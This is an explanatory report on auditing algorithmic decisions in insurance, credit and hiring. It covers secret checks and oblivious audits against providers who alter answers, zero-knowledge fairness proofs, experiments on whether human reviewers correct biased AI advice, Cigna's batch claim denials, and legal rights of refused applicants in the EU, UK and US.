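If the provider could recognise half the checks (q = 0.5), the 88% would fall to 64%. The bigger problem is that even 100 secret checks would detect two altered answers only 39% of the time. In an audit of 200 older and 200 younger policyholders, two altered answers are enough to change the measured gap by a percentage point. Secret checks will therefore usually expose a provider that is far from meeting the standard, but will often miss one that only just fails it.

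### Hiding which answers the auditor will use

Godinot and colleagues designed the *oblivious audit* to make small alterations less effective. The insurer and the auditor first agree on a large set of bills, say 2,000. The insurer records its model's verdict on each bill and gives the auditor a *digest*, a code computed from all the verdicts that lets her detect any later change to them. She then picks 400 of the bills at random and collects their verdicts without revealing which bills she picked.

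She does this with *private information retrieval*. For each bill, she sends an encrypted list that marks one position in the table. The insurer's software combines the list with the whole table without decrypting the list, and returns an encrypted result that only she can open. A single retrieval from a one-gibibyte table took about 0.12 seconds, and a table of 2,000 verdicts is far smaller.

Suppose the audit allows a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups of equal size, the model's real gap is 11, and the insurer pays about half of all bills. In an ordinary audit of 400 bills, two altered answers could be enough to pass, and 20 secret checks would catch at least one of them 9.5% of the time. With 2,000 candidate bills, it takes ten altered answers to bring the overall gap down to 10 points. That is the same share of the answers, so 20 checks are no more likely to find one.

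The benefit comes from choosing 400 bills at random. Chance typically moves the gap in such a sample by four or five points in either direction, so a provider whose overall gap is exactly at the limit would fail about half the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to alter about 84 answers, and the 20 checks would then detect this 58% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues' own theorem gives no usable number in this example. Its very cautious margin for sampling error comes to 21 percentage points here, which is larger than the whole tolerance of 10 points. Even when the theorem does give a number, that many alterations would be enough to pass with a chosen probability, but it isn't necessarily the fewest a provider would need.

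The researchers applied their formulas to data on credit card customers, criminal risk assessments and social media posts. In each case, they assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of its model's gap. The table shows the chance of detection with 50 secret checks.

| Data and groups compared | Answers altered: ordinary audit | Answers altered: oblivious audit | Detection: ordinary audit | Detection: oblivious audit |
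|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk (COMPAS), race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, sex | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The oblivious audit roughly doubled the chance of detection where that chance was low, but this result assumes that the provider removes the gap entirely. The researchers assumed this because, by the paper's figures, the margin for sampling error exceeded the tolerance in every case. Removing the whole gap requires altering twice the share of answers that removing half of it does, which accounts for the doubling. A provider willing to risk failing the audit could alter fewer. The hate speech result is low because the original gap was under one percentage point and the smallest group made up only 8% of the posts, so the provider would need to alter very few answers.

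The method also requires a regulator with the power to impose it and candidate bills that resemble the insurer's everyday claims. The digest shows that the table of verdicts hasn't changed, but not that the model used on real claims produced it. To verify that, the auditor still depends on secret checks with known answers. The insurer also has to process 2,000 bills instead of 400, which costs almost nothing if software makes the decision but far more if a physician reviews each rejection.

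### What does a zero-knowledge proof of fairness certify?

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. As *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains, a company can use one to show that a secret model meets a standard of accuracy or fairness on a given test set. An insurer could prove, for example, that its model's payment rates for older and younger policyholders differ by at most 2 percentage points on 1,000 specified bills. The regulator checks the proof by computer and learns nothing about the weights. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, a model with a larger gap on those bills can't pass.

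The proof covers only that model and those bills. It doesn't show that everyday claims resemble the 1,000 bills, that the insurer uses the same model and threshold on real claims, or that the model's verdicts are right. The regulator also doesn't learn why a gap exists, which she might have discovered from the weights or training data.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes proofs that a company trained its model correctly on a particular dataset, which the company can keep secret. Such a proof could be valid even if the dataset consisted of unfair decisions. Godinot and colleagues cite work by Franzese and colleagues (2025) on certificates that verify fairness on the data a model receives in use, so the result depends less on the choice of test set. Godinot and colleagues also note that cryptographic methods typically require the provider's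 active cooperation and can take a lot of computing. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, who favour comparing two sources, say that regulation does not currently support zero-knowledge proofs.

### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Companies worry that an auditor with wide access could leak their models or training methods. Cen and Alur write that the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial product. The risk of a leak is a serious objection to handing over weights and source code, but a weak one to black-box queries, which reveal only outputs.

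Casper and colleagues propose three ways to limit leaks. An auditor could send her analysis to the company's servers and receive only the results, without ever holding a copy of the weights. She could work at the company's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Or she could sign a confidentiality agreement backed by legal penalties, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that competitors regularly recruit a company's employees, who may therefore be a greater risk than auditors.

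The first arrangement is still hard to design because some combinations of results could let someone reconstruct the weights. The auditor must also rely on the company to run her analysis on the right model. Even an auditor who holds the weights should run some past claims through the model and compare its decisions with the letters policyholders received. If a company refuses all access, a court may order it to hand over documents in a lawsuit, as in the case against UnitedHealth.

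Privacy matters most for past records and training data, which at a health insurer contain people's diagnoses. Black-box tests with invented bills reveal no personal data. Comparing letters with the audit interface's answers requires real files, but a few hundred are enough, and the auditor can ask policyholders for permission. EU data protection law requires such measures to be "appropriate, necessary and proportionate", which is a reason to start with queries and request personal records only when the audit question can't be answered without them.

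Queries also take the least work, because analysing weights requires specialists, who have to adapt their methods to each model. Secret checks take little work once the auditor has the letters, but experts would need many hours to prepare a large private set of correctly judged bills.

How much evidence a provider will offer depends partly on who has the burden of proof in the audit. Cen and Alur point out that if an audit presumes a model is fair until the evidence shows otherwise, the provider has no incentive to disclose more than it must. If the provider has to prove that its model is fair, it has a reason to supply records and allow more queries. But a small employer with a fair model may have too few applicants to prove it.

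## Does a human reviewer catch the model's mistakes?

Deployers often respond to doubts about a model by saying that a person checks its verdicts, as UnitedHealth does for nH Predict. In a survey cited by Kyra Wilson, a University of Washington researcher, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review (University of Washington, 2025). An audit of the model alone can't show whether these reviewers improve its verdicts, because that depends on which cases they see, how many errors they catch and how many correct verdicts they overturn.

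### Four forms of review

| What the reviewer does | What she can catch | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decides each case, with the model's verdict as advice | Any error that shows in the file, if she reads it | Errors she would have made herself, or accepts because the model made them |
| Approves each verdict before it takes effect | Obvious errors, such as a misread document | Anything that takes longer to find than the time she has |
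| Checks a sample of verdicts | Errors in the sample, and patterns across it | Individual errors outside the sample |
| Sees only appeals | Wrong refusals that people contest | Wrong approvals, and wrong refusals that nobody contests |

Suppose a model returns 10,000 verdicts and 8% of them, or 800, are wrong. Reviewers open a random quarter of the files, which contain about 200 of the errors, and catch half of those. They correct 100 verdicts, so 700, or 7% of the total, remain wrong. If e is the model's error rate, r the share of verdicts that reviewers see and c the share of errors they catch among those, the remaining error rate is

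e × (1 − rc)

If the reviewers caught every error in the quarter of files they open, 6% of verdicts would still be wrong, compared with 4% if they opened every file but still caught only half the errors.

The formula holds only if reviewers never overturn a correct verdict. The quarter they review also contains 2,300 correct verdicts, and if they wrongly overturn 4% of these, they add 92 errors and cancel nearly all of the benefit.

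A deployer can catch more errors with the same number of reviewers by choosing which cases they check. If a model gets 800 of 10,000 cases wrong, and 60% of those errors are in the quarter of cases closest to the decision threshold, reviewers who check that quarter and catch half of its errors will correct 240 verdicts and leave 5.6% of all verdicts wrong. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues from a case study of credit lending that human judgement matters most in ambiguous cases. But when software misreads a document, the score can be far from the threshold, and reviewers who check only the cases near it would miss the error.

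Appeals correct fewer errors. Suppose 500 of the 800 errors are wrong refusals. If people appeal 5% of those refusals and win every appeal, the deployer corrects 25 errors and 775 remain.

### An experiment with biased hiring advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when one should question it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested for it with 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes in total to pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. Names and student societies signalled their race. These four were equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two people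 from one racial group and one from the other.

Participants did this four times, first without advice and then once each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The researchers invented the recommendations but based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés. Some participants saw advice that matched common racial stereotypes, and others saw the opposite. The table gives the results for the eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

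| Advice | How often it favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | Equal numbers recommended | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices were about as biased as the advice when its bias was moderate, and they corrected about a tenth of the bias when it was severe. Participants who thought the advice was poor still followed it in some conditions.

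Each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, and even a careful reader can't detect a bias between groups from a single set. The four candidates were also equally qualified, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore measures whether reviewers correct a bias between equals, not whether they would accept a clearly worse candidate.

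The participants were not professional recruiters, though in an exploratory analysis hiring experience made no clear difference. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research in which even experienced recruiters who distrusted AI sometimes accepted its inconsistent advice.

The university's announcement reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The paper gives weaker support for this. Taking the test first changed how participants' choices differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. For high-status jobs, participants who took the test first tended to choose Black and Hispanic candidates more often. With Asian candidates, the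 main change was that participants chose them less often for low-status jobs. The analysis did not show that the test made people less likely to follow the AI.

### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender, nationality and details such as education and income, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

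Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with one of the models. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with a model whether it took account of gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

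The models had little influence, but it was enough to change who got chosen. Without a model, the professionals favoured women over men. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, despite the warning. With or without a model, they favoured the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred, and to about the same degree. The data fit both the summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024), which said reviewers largely ignored the AI, and the later one by EU Policy Lab (2025), which emphasised that they followed fair and unfair advice equally often.

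Differences between the two experiments could explain why people agreed closely with the AI in one and little in the other. In the American experiment the candidates were equally good, so the advice could break the tie. The European professionals had money at stake and opinions about what mattered, and they compared applicants who differed in age, education and income. They made their choices in summer 2023, and professionals' attitudes to AI advice may have changed since. In both experiments, however, biased advice moved people's choices in the direction of the bias.

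### Judges with and without a risk score

An experiment with invented applicants can't show whether review improves real decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge either releases the person on a signed promise to return or demands cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge saw a risk assessment based on the person's age and criminal record, with a recommendation for or against cash bail. The software also calculated a recommendation in the other half, but the judge did not see it.

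The judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in 76% when they had, so it had some influence. But seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often they were wrong, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The researchers could compare the numbers of wrong decisions despite selective labels because chance alone had decided which cases came with advice. In a large trial, the half with advice and the half without should therefore contain the same share of people who would return to court if released, even though nobody knows that share.

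Suppose each half has 1,000 cases.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a promise | 750 | 720 |
| Released and missed court | 150 | 135 |
| Released and came back | 600 | 585 |

If U people in each half would come back when released on a promise, the judges demanded cash bail unnecessarily from U − 600 people without advice and from U − 585 with it. The advice therefore led to 15 more unnecessary bail demands and 15 fewer mistaken releases, so the total number of errors stayed the same. The researchers can calculate these differences without knowing U, but not the total number of errors in either half. The method also requires that the person on trial doesn't know whether the judge saw the advice, since knowing might affect whether he comes back.

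The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the judges had always followed the software's recommendation. They could give only a range, because some people whom the software would have released had received cash bail, but the range was narrow enough to show that the software alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. The result was similar when Llama 3, a language model, was tested alone. In the New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, however, a purpose-built model did better than judges, so the value of a human reviewer depends on which model she reviews.

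These results come from 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and the researchers call them an illustration of their method, not their final findings. The results are in line with the wider literature. Reviewing research on AI and judges in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Reviewers also differ. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges in another American bail system and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. A high override rate therefore isn't evidence of good review.

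### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In the trials, people at least had the files in front of them. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the health insurer Cigna were refusing claims without opening the patient's file. They used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software marked a claim for refusal if the test or treatment wasn't on Cigna's list of those accepted for the diagnosis, and a company doctor then signed the refusals electronically in batches. PxDx is a list of rules, much simpler than a trained model, but the doctors were in the same position as anyone who approves a model's verdicts.

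According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that submitting 50 refusals took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they kept nobody from getting care. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved, so its figures don't show what share of claims Cigna refused. They also don't show how many of the refusals were wrong.

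Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. A full review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list, so Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without looking at them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. Having a doctor read each file could have cost more than it saved.

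Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after a Cigna doctor refused to cover his $350 blood test, which had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer overturned the decision that both Cigna doctors had signed, and Cigna eventually paid.

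Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that two of them could not sue over PxDx because PxDx had not processed their claims. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the judge accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients may find it hard to tell whether PxDx was used to deny their claims, because a doctor's signature on a letter doesn't show whether the doctor read the file.

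Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), whose heading names two other plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 24 August shows that the two sides were still gathering evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the two sides had agreed to share witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The documents may show how long doctors spent on claims and what they could see on their screens.

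### Does a committee do better?

There is little evidence on committees. In all the experiments above, people decided alone. Gaudeul and colleagues later held group discussions with some of their participants to explore their reasoning, but not to test whether discussion improved their choices.

A committee's procedure could greatly affect whether it corrects the model's mistakes. Suppose a residency programme's model wrongly marks an applicant "refuse", and each of six committee members has a 30% chance of noticing the error if she reads the file. If all six read it independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one notices (1 − 0.7⁶). If that person can persuade the others, the committee will usually correct the error. If the members simply vote and need four votes to overturn the mark, the chance of correcting it falls to 7%. If they divide the files so that one member reads each,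 the chance is at most 30%.

Older research on groups gives some reason to doubt that committee members will persuade one another to correct a model's mistake. In a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of students chose between fictitious candidates for student president. They talked mostly about facts that everyone already knew, and often missed the best candidate when the facts in his favour were spread among different members. Similarly, everyone on a committee sees the model's mark, but only one person may know a detail from a long file. The students had no machine recommendation, so this is only an analogy. A residency programme could test it directly by hiding the marks for a random half of its applications, as the Wisconsin trial did, and comparing the committee's decisions.

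### Green's critique

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that a human reviewer can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He cites evidence that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight therefore creates a false sense of security, he argues, and lets agencies adopt faulty systems that the public might otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision. Green proposes requiring agencies to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works.

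Even weak review can reduce errors. In the earlier example, it lowered the error rate from 8% to 7%. But Green is concerned that the promise of review leads people to accept systems they would otherwise reject. If an insurer that would have insisted on a model with an 8% error rate accepts one with 10% because a person will check it, review that reduces errors by the same proportion still leaves 8.75% of decisions wrong. With any model whose error rate is above about 9.1%, the insurer would end up with more errors than if it had used the 8% model without review. The experiments on reviewers don't measure how often agencies or companies lower their standards in this way.

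### Can better design make review work?

Defenders of human review reply that its failures come from poor design. They propose that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the model's verdict, have enough time and the authority to disagree, and receive some cases with known errors to keep them alert. Each proposal is plausible, but the experimental evidence is stronger for some than for others.

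Having the reviewer record her judgement before she sees the model's decision has the clearest rationale. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the model is wrong 80 times, the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. She will disagree with the model in 164 cases, including 72 of its 80 errors, and a second reviewer could concentrate on those 164. She will catch fewer errors if she tends to make the same mistakes as the model. In the University of Washington experiment, people without advice chose evenly between groups, so recording their first choice would have preserved an unbiased judgement. But nobody chose first and then saw advice on the same candidates, so the experiment can't show whether people would have kept their first choice.

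A reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim would certainly benefit from more time, since nobody can read a medical file that fast. It is less clear whether more time would have helped the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, who had about a minute for each qualified résumé. The researchers did not vary the time, and a longer look at one set of candidates would not have revealed a pattern across many sets. Extra time also costs money, and Cigna's calculation on the nerve test shows why a company might refuse to pay for it.

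Reviewers need the authority to overrule the model, but they can use it to introduce mistakes as well as correct them. The European professionals were free to reject the advice and did so partly to suit their own preferences. In interviews, some also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model and for feedback on whether they had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend both, and also recommend monitoring overrides and outcomes, but they did not test whether these measures work.

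Planted errors would provide some of that feedback and let an auditor measure c, the share of errors that reviewers catch. In the earlier example, reviewers who open 2,500 files find 100 errors and would report an error rate of 4%. If they catch only 50 of 100 planted errors, the auditor can estimate that they also missed half of the real errors, so the true rate is about 8%.

This works only if the planted errors are like the real ones. The unqualified candidate in the University of Washington experiment served as a similar check on attention, although the AI never recommended him. Participants picked him in 15% of trials, which the researchers discarded. In the remaining trials, people who had passed this check still followed biased advice up to 90% of the time. An employer that plants résumés with missing qualifications will learn whether its recruiters notice the gaps. To find out whether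 they correct a bias between groups, it would have to give them many sets of equally qualified candidates with biased recommendations, and compare their choices with those they make unaided.

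## What can a person who has been refused demand?

A refused applicant usually has only one letter and has to get everything else from the company, which can compare thousands of its own decisions. Her remedies come roughly in order, because she has to learn that a model was involved before she can ask for an explanation of its output, and she has to see her data before she can correct it. A human review or an appeal is more likely to help once she knows what went wrong. Which of these remedies she can get depends on where she lives and on whether she applied for a loan, a job or an insurance payment.

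### Finding out that a model took part

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law on reports about consumers, requires American employers to warn applicants before acting on a background check. If they go ahead after a reasonable wait, they must send a second notice, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains. But employers usually run these checks after a conditional job offer. Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* points out that scoring software has ended most candidacies weeks earlier, without any such notice.

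From 1 July 2027, a California employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must say so in a written notice. According to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the notice must also confirm that a person corroborated the system's output and name someone to contact. The law, SB 947, does not cover hiring. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would have covered it.

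A notice gives the worker someone to question, but it doesn't show how much the system's output mattered. She can learn even less from not getting one. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* observes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so the employer is the first to judge whether it owes a notice, and a manager who calls the score one factor among several may decide that it doesn't.

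### When a score counts as the decision

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has a stronger rule. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to.

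Many lenders use scores they didn't compute, which leaves a possible gap in this protection. A credit agency can say that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision, while the bank can say that it doesn't know how the agency arrived at the number. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved.

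A lender refused a man credit on the basis of his SCHUFA score. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, he asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data about him. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Both the agency and the lender must therefore comply with Article 22, according to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* It sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring.

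A lender's past decisions can partly show whether it draws strongly on a score. Suppose two banks buy the same score, and each has 1,000 applicants who score below 60 and 1,000 who score above it. The first bank refuses 980 of the low scorers and 20 of the high scorers. The second refuses 550 of the low scorers and 450 of the high scorers. The score nearly determines the outcome at the first bank but has little influence at the second. An applicant with one refusal can't tell which kind of bank refused her, so she needs a regulator or a court to obtain the bank's records of past decisions.

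The judgment concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a hiring vendor whose score determines which applications recruiters open. It applies less clearly to nH Predict if, as UnitedHealth says, the forecast only helps to set a review date and a physician decides.

### What an explanation must contain

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the SCHUFA judgment left open how much a person can learn about the logic of an automated decision. The CJEU answered that question in February 2025, in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. According to the CJEU's press release, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved.

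In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that the explanation given to a refused person must let them understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their personal data it used and how. It can do this by showing how far different data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed list of every computing step isn't enough, because most people could not understand either.

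The lender in the earlier example doubled an applicant's income and subtracted three times her debts. A useful letter would tell her that the lender used these two figures, give the amounts it had on file, and add that she would have been approved with 3,000 more in income. She could then spot an error in the income figure and redo the sum. But the letter wouldn't let her find out whether the lender applied the same rule to everyone else. An explanation may also misstate what the model did, and she usually can't check whether it does.

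A company may object that the details are trade secrets. The dispute then goes to a regulator or court, which can examine the material in private and decide how much the customer should see, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The regulator or court may therefore learn more about the model than the customer does.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes the final decision using a model's output. It covers listed high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and admission to education. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant could use this right even if a recruiter had read her file. Someone whose health insurance claim was rejected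 probably could not, because the list covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but doesn't mention claims.

It is also unclear when people can start to use Article 86. In 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, as InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, but it applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules are in that chapter.

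For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations have required a US lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would be an acceptable reason, but "you did not reach our minimum score" would not. The official commentary on the regulations suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If a model uses 300 facts about her, the lender's letter can therefore be accurate and still leave out most of what affected her score.

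The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms must also give reasons for refusing credit. Such guidance is easy to withdraw, and in May 2025 the bureau rescinded its 2024 guidance on scores used in employment decisions. The duty itself is more secure because it comes from a statute and a formal regulation. Federal law gives job applicants no similar general right to know why an employer rejected them.

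### Seeing and correcting the data

The most direct attempt to win such access for job applicants is a lawsuit that two rejected applicants, Kistler and Bhaumik, filed in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act against Eightfold, the vendor of Match Score. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), alleges that Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" and that employers often discard the lowest-ranked before anyone reads their applications. The women say they had no chance to see or dispute the reports about them.

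Their argument depends on two definitions in the Act. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to supply reports to others. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency that bears on matters such as a person's character or personal characteristics, and that a company uses to decide on credit, insurance or employment. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold and its scores fit both definitions. If they are right, applicants would have the same rights to see and dispute a score as they have with a background check.

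Eightfold replies that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). An opinion piece, TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, supports this view by comparing Eightfold to a company that sells database software, which doesn't become a reporting agency when its customers use the software to store personal data.

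The comparison works best if Eightfold analyses only what an employer and its applicants provide. The complaint alleges that it also draws on outside sources such as LinkedIn and on data from more than a billion profiles. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that a company spokesperson denied part of this, telling Reuters that Eightfold doesn't "scrape social media and the like". The source of the data mattered under the bureau's 2024 guidance, which suggested that a company could count as a reporting agency if it generated scores using public data or data from other employers. The bureau has since rescinded that guidance, and FindLaw describes the applicants' position now as a legal grey area.

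The case is now in a federal court in California. Eightfold's motion to dismiss has been ready for a decision since July 2026, and Mondaq's account, written after the court cancelled an August hearing, reports no ruling. A decision for the applicants would also affect employers, because it would mean employers had owed notices to people they have already rejected.

According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, the applicants suing Eightfold need to show only that it compiled consumer reports without following the required procedures, not that its scores were biased or wrong. They could therefore win without the court determining whether any of the scores were accurate.

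A right to correct the data would work better for some errors than for others. If software has misread an applicant's start date, she can send a contract and have the date corrected. But if the software labels her an "introvert", a label mentioned in Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), no document can prove it wrong. She also can't correct the weight a model gives to a career break she really took.

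Correcting the record doesn't change the decision unless the employer runs the model again, and by then the job may be filled. The employer must also have kept the score. Mondaq advises employers to settle their retention rules before their notices, because they can't disclose or correct a deleted score.

### Asking for a person to decide

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or on consent to automate a significant decision must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a business could then justify automation simply by designing its service around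 it.

By November 2026, the EU had not adopted the GDPR amendments, though it had adopted the AI Act changes from the same package. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the data protection part on 21 October, but the European Parliament had yet to agree its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The member states' text would also let a company treat a request for personal data as excessive if it can show that the person had "an abusive intention". Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm.

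The United Kingdom has already changed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows fully automated decisions with significant effects if the company informs the person and lets her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matters for insurance claims. A decision counts as fully automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement, so a company should not be able to avoid these duties by having a reviewer sign whatever the model returns.

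California's SB 947 is more specific about what the human has to do. If an employer relies primarily on a system's output to dismiss someone, a person must corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that unions sponsored the bill and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. The notice, the data and the reviewer's evidence would let her challenge a factual error, such as approved leave recorded as an absence.

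Several states have separate rules for health insurance. Since 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually. State insurance laws generally don't cover Medicare Advantage plans, like those in the UnitedHealth case, or employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

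Under these laws, a patient can learn who is responsible for a refusal, but the reporting on Cigna gives reason to doubt that the doctor who signs has always read the file.

A right to a procedure doesn't always include a right to a correct result. In a recent California case that didn't involve AI, a university turned down a job applicant because of old drug convictions, and he sued under a state law that requires employers to assess such applicants individually. The Legal 500's *California Courts Cannot Second-Guess The Outcome Of An Employer's Individualized Assessment* (2026) reports that the appeal court could check whether the university had followed the required steps, but could not overrule its assessment. To get damages for a faulty notice, he would also have had to prove that it caused him actual harm. If courts read SB 947 in the same way, an employee could more easily challenge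 an employer for skipping a review than for doing one badly.

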